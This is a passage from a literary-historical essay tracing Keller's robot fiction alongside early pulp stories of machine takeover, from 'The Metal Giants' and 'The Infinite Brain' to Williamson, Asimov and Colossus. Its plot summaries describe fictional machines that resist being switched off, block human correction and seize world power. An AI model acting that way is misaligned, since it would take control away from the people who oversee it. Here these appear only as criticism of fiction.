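Amazing Stories says that Televox, which Roy Wensley of Westinghouse built in 1927, "almost certainly" inspired Keller's robots. But Drach says that the first robot came to New York from London in January 1929, and that it was crude but could walk, talk and obey a few simple commands. Televox was American and had already appeared in New York in February 1928, as Marsh relates in *Elektro the Moto-Man Had the Biggest Brain at the 1939 World's Fair*. According to *1927 – Televox*, a page on the robot history website cyberneticzoo, its first version responded to three tuned tones, and Televox never had true voice control.

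Drach's description fits a British robot named Eric much better. Hoggett's *1928 – Eric Robot*, on the same website, collects press reports about it. Captain W. H. Richards and the engineer A. H. Reffell built Eric in Surrey to replace the Duke of York in opening a model engineering exhibition in London in September 1928. The aluminium figure looked like a knight in armour, with blue sparks at its teeth. It stood up, bowed and gave a four-minute speech. Richards brought it to New York in early January 1929. Afflictor's *Old Print Article* reproduces a *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* report from 20 January that describes Eric's first American stage appearance the day before.

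Two details do not match. Eric could not walk, although at least one American newspaper had reported that it walked back to its chair. Drach also says that the voice came from a phonograph, which Richards denied using. Hoggett thinks that a hidden person answered the audience's questions by wireless. No source found connects Keller with Eric directly, but the place and month are too specific to fit Televox. If Keller did mean Eric, he wrote at least this part of the story quickly rather than taking it from an old manuscript, since the June issue came out in early May, according to Author Wars' *Science Wonder Stories, June 1929*.

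Televox is a better match than Eric for "The Psychophonic Nurse". The name Eastinghouse suggests Westinghouse, which made Televox, and the nurse responds to coded sounds. Eric's London debut probably came too late to influence a story in a November magazine. A possible model for the robot that directs traffic is Telelux, a light-controlled machine that Westinghouse introduced in 1929, according to Black Gate, but the year alone does not show whether Keller could have heard of it in time.

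### Ball's remedy

Ball uses his fortune to buy his way into football, radio and television. He trains a team of men, and they beat the robot champions. Amazing Stories compares their win to the legend of John Henry, the railway worker who beats a steam drill in a race. But winning at football proves nothing about jobs. A robot that needs no wages can be worse than a man at selling tickets and still be cheaper to use, as Teeple had already calculated in his nurse's case.

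The victory doesn't settle the matter in the story either. Soon afterward, the waves that carry radio and television and control the robots stop. Ball announces that he hired an inventor named Scherer to build the device responsible. He tells the companies that they ruined sport and turned mankind into "a selfish, introverted, anti-social animal" for money. Scherer will restore the waves the next day, and a group of humanitarians will then watch the companies. If the group thinks their work is harmful, it will warn them, and if they persist, it will have Scherer stop the waves again.

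Nobody oversees this committee, since Ball chose the idea and pays the members, and neither the companies nor the public can vote them out. He condemns businessmen for changing everyone's life without asking, then claims the same power for himself because he is rich and means well. *Amazing Stories* calls this faith in a technocratic elite perhaps the hardest part of the story for a modern reader to accept, though it notes that Wells's utopias had made the idea familiar. *Hugo's Robots* calls the solution backward-looking and too easy.

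The device is at least gentler than the one that cuts off electricity in "The Revolt of the Pedestrians", because Scherer can reverse it. But it stops every use of radio at once, so the committee could not disable a robot policeman without also cutting off a ship's distress calls. The device would presumably not affect a factory machine that took its power from a cable and its orders from a phonograph, as Teeple's nurse does.

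Ball also offers little to the unemployed. His speech dwells on lost sport and on people who stay at home with their own entertainment. The marchers in his dream want to earn a living, but he promises them no wages, no share in the machines and no place on the committee. They would have to rely on his employees to count the loss of their jobs as harm to mankind. Teeple's patents leave the public in a similar position, since one man decides whether anyone else may have the machine.

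## Later takeover stories and the credit historians give Keller

American magazines were already publishing stories about machines taking over the world when Keller began to publish. According to HILOBROW, a website that republishes early science fiction, readers generally consider Michael Williams's *The Mind Machine* (1919), from the pulp magazine *All-Story Weekly*, the first story of a dystopia caused by a rogue artificial intelligence. The literary scholar H. Bruce Franklin writes in his short history *Computers in Fiction* (2000) that the story's living computers seize the cities but eventually disintegrate.

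### "The Metal Giants"

Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* appeared in the December 1926 issue of *Weird Tales*, fourteen months before Keller's first science fiction story. Detmold, a professor of electro-chemistry, builds a conscious brain out of metal. Lanier, his only friend, asks him to consider what "a brain without a soul" might be like, but Detmold calls this theology. After his university forces him out as a fraud, he takes the brain to a farmhouse in West Virginia, gives it eyes, an ear and two flexible arms, and finds a way to keep it conscious without any outside apparatus. The brain learns to read, but it accepts only factual books and never answers his messages. Eventually it carries out an experiment at which he had failed.

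While Detmold spends a month in hospital, the brain works out how to move, takes his tools and leaves. Hamilton has it build mindless machines with tentacles, then partly intelligent servants that stand 300 feet tall on legs. Detmold notes bitterly in his diary that the brain has avoided his mistake by making servants too weak to revolt. The giants destroy the town of Stockton. Detmold gets control of the tentacled machines, apparently by radio, and uses them to build an enormous wheel. He dies when a giant throws him from the controls, but the wheel topples onto the brain and every giant collapses at once.

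The brain clearly holds power here, and Hamilton calls it "A metal king on its throne of metal". When Detmold first sees what it has been building, the word "Frankenstein" beats through his mind. Nobody sells the brain, loses a job to it or grows weak by relying on it, so the story shares almost nothing with Keller's except a dangerous machine.

### Human masters, a hoax and a robot dictator

Many of the threatening robots that followed had human masters. In O. Beckwith's "The Robot Master" (*Air Wonder Stories*, October 1929), a madman at a control board on an artificial island sends robots to bomb New York. Ray Cummings's serial "The Exile of Time" has a robot revolt in 2930, but the contents page of *Astounding Stories* attributes the revolt to "the Treacherous Tugh", a man.

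Miles J. Breuer's "Paradise and Iron" (*Amazing Stories Quarterly*, Summer 1930) comes closer to Keller's concerns. Machines on an island keep the inhabitants in idle luxury and have come to rule them. Breuer combines dependence on machines with a machine takeover, whereas the comfortable automobilists in Keller's "The Revolt of the Pedestrians" still control their cars.

In Hamilton's "The Reign of the Robots" (*Wonder Stories*, December 1931), the robot takeover is a hoax. A society opposed to mechanisation persuades a rich man, Grant Perry, to take a drug that will supposedly send him ten thousand years into the future. He finds an underground city where robots called the Masters rule with deadly rays. He escapes and promises the society twenty million dollars to prevent this future. Then he meets a woman he thought he had left behind there, and learns that the city was a fake built in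 Wisconsin. Perry keeps his promise anyway, on condition that she doesn't go to live in the society's anti-technology colony, and she marries him. G. W. Thomas, who summarises the story in *Hugo's Robots*, finds the hoax disappointing, but the story is an early example of a writer noticing that people can use the fear of machines to raise money.

Harl Vincent's "Rex" (*Astounding*, June 1934) has a real robot ruler. A small change in his mechanical brain frees Rex, a robot surgeon, from human control. He studies human behaviour and sets out to combine the best qualities of people and robots, according to Anthony G. Williams in *Menace of the Machine*, a review of an anthology that reprints the story. Rex removes many people's capacity for emotion, then tries to give himself emotions. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction adds that he takes over the world before his regime falls.

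### "The Infinite Brain"

John Scott Campbell's "The Infinite Brain" appeared in *Science Wonder Stories* in May 1930. Gernsback printed it under the name John C. Campbell, and the writer was not related to the later editor John W. Campbell. The same issue carried the end of Keller's serial "The Evening Star", according to Author Wars' *Science Wonder Stories, May 1930*, so Keller's readers would have had Campbell's story too.

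In Thomas's long summary, an inventor named Anton Des Roubles dies while trying to build an intelligent machine, and his friend Gene finishes the work. When Gene later reaches for the switch, a "long, many-jointed metal arm" catches him round the waist and drags him away. The machine has been watching him through a lens. It turns out to contain Anton's personality and memories, and it and Gene get along for a while, but then it asks for unlimited storage space.

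Once it has the extra storage, its attitude changes completely. It sets out to rule the world, building bombers, a giant walking machine and robots that it controls by radio. It wipes out armies and destroys New York. Gene slips back into Manhattan to stop it, but the machine captures him. It spares him, apparently because it still remembers their friendship, and sends him away with a message for the world. Gene realises that everything depends on radio. Scientists jam the airwaves, which disarms the robots, and the machine retreats and sinks itself beneath an island in the South Seas.

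The machine gains power in stages. At first its keeper can still refuse it things, but he can't turn it off. He then gives it the storage that makes it much more capable, and it acts against everyone else only after that. Keller's baby-minding machine in "The Psychophonic Nurse" never reaches the first stage because its owner disconnects it every night.

Eleven months earlier, in the same magazine, Keller had ended "The Threat of the Robot" with a device that shuts down radio, which stops the robots. Campbell need not have borrowed the idea from him. Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" had already made radio commands the weak point of a robot army in 1926, and any writer who controlled robots by radio might think of interfering with the signal. The shutdowns also differ in purpose, since Keller's hero uses his against companies, while Campbell's scientists use theirs against a machine that has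 power over both companies and governments.

Keller's closest approach to a machine revolt, "The Living Machine", came five years after Campbell's story. In Thomas's summary, even this story's cars start killing because of a businessman's decision. The president of a gasoline monopoly learns that the spherical brain in each car is alive, and he deliberately adds cocaine to the gasoline to hurt the company that makes the cars. The inventor, meanwhile, refuses to make any more because he dislikes seeing living things treated as slaves.

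### John W. Campbell's machines

Before he became the most influential editor in American science fiction, John W. Campbell wrote several stories about people and machines. The last thinking machine narrates his *The Last Evolution* (1932). It remembers a time when most people were useless because machines did all the productive work. When aliens invade, the machines redesign themselves in a single night, according to Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*. Humanity dies out, and the machines, which had been on its side, inherit the world without seizing it.

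In Campbell's "Twilight" (1934) and "Night" (1935), machines again outlast their builders, this time on a dying Earth. In "The Machine" (1935), people get free of a benevolent machine that has supplied all their needs. These stories are about dependence, as are Forster's "The Machine Stops" and some of Keller's. Campbell took a longer view than Keller and was less angry. His idle people may leave better machines behind, rather than losing to a better kind of human as Keller's do.

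In Laurence Manning's "Master of the Brain" (*Wonder Stories*, April 1933), a man wakes around the year 10,000 to find the world ruled by a benevolent supercomputer that supervises everyone from birth to death. People think it is infallible and cannot see why anyone would want to disobey reason. The story's entry in ITTDB, a database of time-travel fiction, describes the danger as the moment when the Brain realises that people are superfluous.

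### Asimov and the fear of robots

Isaac Asimov built three rules into his fictional robots. The robots must not harm a human being, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. He worked out these Three Laws of Robotics in discussions with John W. Campbell and set them out in "Runaround" (*Astounding*, March 1942). Asimov said he was responding to an irrational fear that robots will turn on their makers, which he called the "Frankenstein complex".

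The Encyclopedia's entry on robots disputes this history. It finds little evidence of such a fear in the stories published around September 1940, when Asimov's own first robot story appeared. Sympathetic robots were in fashion. In Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (1938), a man marries a mechanical woman, and the hero of Eando Binder's "I, Robot" (1939) is a kindly robot.

Both accounts can be right if Asimov, who was born in 1920, was thinking of the magazines of his boyhood. "The Infinite Brain" fits his complaint. By 1935 the pattern was familiar enough for Binder to joke about it in "The Robot Aliens", where a cabinet minister lists the usual explanations for strange metal visitors, including thinking machines that destroyed a mad scientist and ran amok. In 1946 the narrator of Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" still referred to the "ambitious robots you read about" that decide to wipe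 out humanity. Asimov was describing a real cliché, though it had passed its peak when he started writing.

Keller is a poor example of the cliché of robots turning on their makers, because his robot nurse and football players never do. A law against robots harming people also would not save a ticket seller's job. Asimov's first robot story, like "The Psychophonic Nurse", is about a mechanical nursemaid, but Asimov took the opposite side and made the mother's distrust of the robot the problem.

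### From Williamson to *The Terminator*

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding*, July 1947), robots called humanoids take over by following their orders "to serve man, to obey, and to guard men from harm". They apply these orders so literally that they let nobody do anything dangerous, and they use drugs or brain surgery to make unhappy people content.

Williamson's story combines replacement with machine takeover, and its humanoids follow their instructions as literally as Keller's mechanical nurse does. The nurse's owner can remove a faulty response, but Williamson's people can't correct the humanoids, because the humanoids would treat that as a danger to them. The Encyclopedia links the return of sinister robots in these years to the atom bomb, which had made readers suspicious of technology, and not to any earlier robot story. Williamson reversed the moral in a sequel,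 *The Humanoids*, possibly at Campbell's suggestion.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a computer takes control of humanity. Franklin writes that the 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, brought this idea to a wide audience. *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels did the same for the idea of robots at war with people.

Thomas says "The Infinite Brain" is certainly a precursor of stories about giant computers such as *Colossus*, and also finds the robot war of *The Terminator* in it. "Precursor" is fair if it means only that Campbell's story came first. There is little evidence that later writers could easily have read it. Author Wars' *The Infinite Brain* lists only one later edition, a reissue of the entire magazine. By the 1960s, real computers filled rooms and helped to run air defences, so Jones did not need a pulp story to imagine one in charge.

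### Critics on Keller

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives Keller his clearest credit in its entry *Machines*. Brian Stableford writes there that suspicion of technology was widespread in the early magazines, "particularly in the work of David H Keller", although Gernsback's optimism balanced it. The entry *Automation* names Keller and Breuer as writers with reservations about automatic production. The entry on robots uses "The Psychophonic Nurse" as its first example of the ambivalent robot stories in the pulps. None of these entries identifies a later writer influenced by Keller.

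Stableford may even give Keller too little credit. He says that the pulps' stories about marvellous machines largely lacked awareness of social consequences, and he names Robert A. Heinlein as one of the first writers to meet Campbell's demand for such awareness, in 1940. But Keller's "The Threat of the Robot", published in 1929, follows the social effects of television and robots from empty stadiums to unemployed marchers, although its reasoning is patchy and its solution is bad.

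John Clute, who wrote the Encyclopedia's entry on Keller, thinks Keller's inventiveness and gloom deserve more attention. But he says Keller "fatally scanted the actual craft of writing" and for that reason will probably never be fully appreciated. Keller lost his wide American readership at the start of the so-called Golden Age, the period from the late 1930s when Campbell's *Astounding* shaped the genre. Clute connects the decline to the new writers' confidence that people could understand and manage the universe, which Keller did not share.

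Everett Bleiler, a bibliographer who summarised early magazine fiction story by story, was harsher. He called Keller "a very poor technician" with "no power of criticism", and thought the racist stories that begin with "The Menace" were probably the most offensive in early science fiction. But he praised "The Revolt of the Pedestrians" as powerful and "rigorous in logic", and considered it one of the few Keller stories worth reading. Asimov and the anthologist Martin Greenberg thought that few science fiction writers of the period were as "conceptually sophisticated". Sam Moskowitz, his early biographer, valued him for writing about ordinary people. These critics are judging the quality of Keller's ideas and prose, so their praise can't establish that he influenced other writers.

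Thomas gives Hamilton the credit for killer robots, citing "The Metal Giants", "The Reign of the Robots" and "The Comet Doom". The last, about aliens in metal bodies, appeared in *Amazing Stories* a month before Keller's debut. The dates support Hamilton over Keller, but Thomas goes too far if he means that Hamilton originated the idea. In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899), a chess-playing machine murders its inventor. Hamilton added an army of machines under a brain that wanted to rule. Thomas praises Keller instead for forecasting pay-per-view television, factory robots and self-driving cars.

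### Did later writers use him?

In Fritz Leiber's "X Marks the Pedwalk" (*Worlds of Tomorrow*, April 1963), pedestrians and motorists are at war. The story begins with a violent encounter between a woman on foot and a car, as does Keller's "The Revolt of the Pedestrians." Poor pedestrians live in a Slum Ring and rich motorists in the suburbs. The two sides' leaders eventually agree on absurd new rules to limit the killing, according to Project Gutenberg's summary.

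Leiber was seventeen when Keller's story came out and could have read it. He could also have got the idea from real traffic, which had been killing pedestrians for decades and which many writers might exaggerate into a war. The plots also soon diverge. Keller's pedestrians live in the mountains and wipe out their enemies, whereas Leiber's live in the city and negotiate. Leiber may have drawn on Keller's story, but the resemblance isn't enough to make that likely without a remark by Leiber or some borrowed detail.

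Reprints and adaptations are better evidence because they show that a story was still reaching people. In 1954 the American television series *Pepsi-Cola Playhouse* broadcast a version of "The Psychophonic Nurse" with Lee Marvin as the father, so viewers who had never seen a pulp magazine could have encountered Keller's mechanical nurse. But the story is about a machine replacing a person, and it contains no rebellion that *Colossus* or *The Terminator* could have drawn on.

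*Fantastic* magazine reprinted *The Metal Doom*, Keller's novel about the end of metal, in 1967 and 1968, but by then his reputation rested largely on horror and fantasy. His horror story "The Thing in the Cellar" has been reprinted fourteen times. *The Threat of the Robot and Other Nightmarish Futures*, a collection built around his warnings, came out only in 2012, too late to have shaped any of the works that made machine takeover famous. Writers who knew his robots before then had probably read about them in old magazines. Many future writers read those magazines, and Keller's serial "The Human Termites" caused a considerable stir among fans in 1929.

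A later writer's own acknowledgement of a debt to Keller would be stronger evidence than any of this. Neither Thomas nor Clute names a writer whom Keller influenced, though Thomas traces debts to several other contributors to Gernsback's magazines. He says that Anthony Pelcher's "The Soulless Entity" (1931), in which the police blame a robot for a murder, inspired a Binder story about a robot on trial, and through it two of Asimov's novels. He also says that Nat Schachner's "The Robot Technocrat" (1933), with its equation for predicting history, suggested the beginning of Asimov's *Foundation* series. He makes these connections without quoting any statement from Binder or Asimov.

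Some histories and anthologies of artificial intelligence in fiction omit Keller altogether. Franklin discusses Forster, Čapek, "The Metal Giants", "Rex", John W. Campbell, Williamson and *Colossus*, but never mentions Keller. Mike Ashley's British Library anthology *Menace of the Machine* includes "The Machine Stops" and "Rex" among its fourteen works, but nothing by Keller. Although Asimov and Greenberg thought highly of his ideas, they left him out of *Machines That Think* (1984), the anthology of 29 stories about computers and robots they edited with Patricia Warrick.

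These omissions are hard to excuse on the ground that Keller wrote about replacement and not about intelligent machines taking power, because both Franklin and Ashley include S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", which appeared in the same year as "The Threat of the Robot". Wright's story takes Keller's argument about replacement further, with machines taking over one human activity after another until people stop having children and the species ends.

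Some of Keller's inventions also had precedents in earlier fiction. Franklin describes M. L. Campbell's "The Automatic Maid-of-All-Work" (1893), whose machine has built-in programs for household tasks that the operator selects by switching wires. The numbered orders in "The Psychophonic Nurse", published 35 years later, are similar. George Parsons Lathrop's "In the Deep of Time" (1879) had vast automated factories, each run by one person at a keyboard. The fictional author in Keller's story imagines a factory with a single mechanic, and he goes further than Lathrop only when he removes the mechanic.
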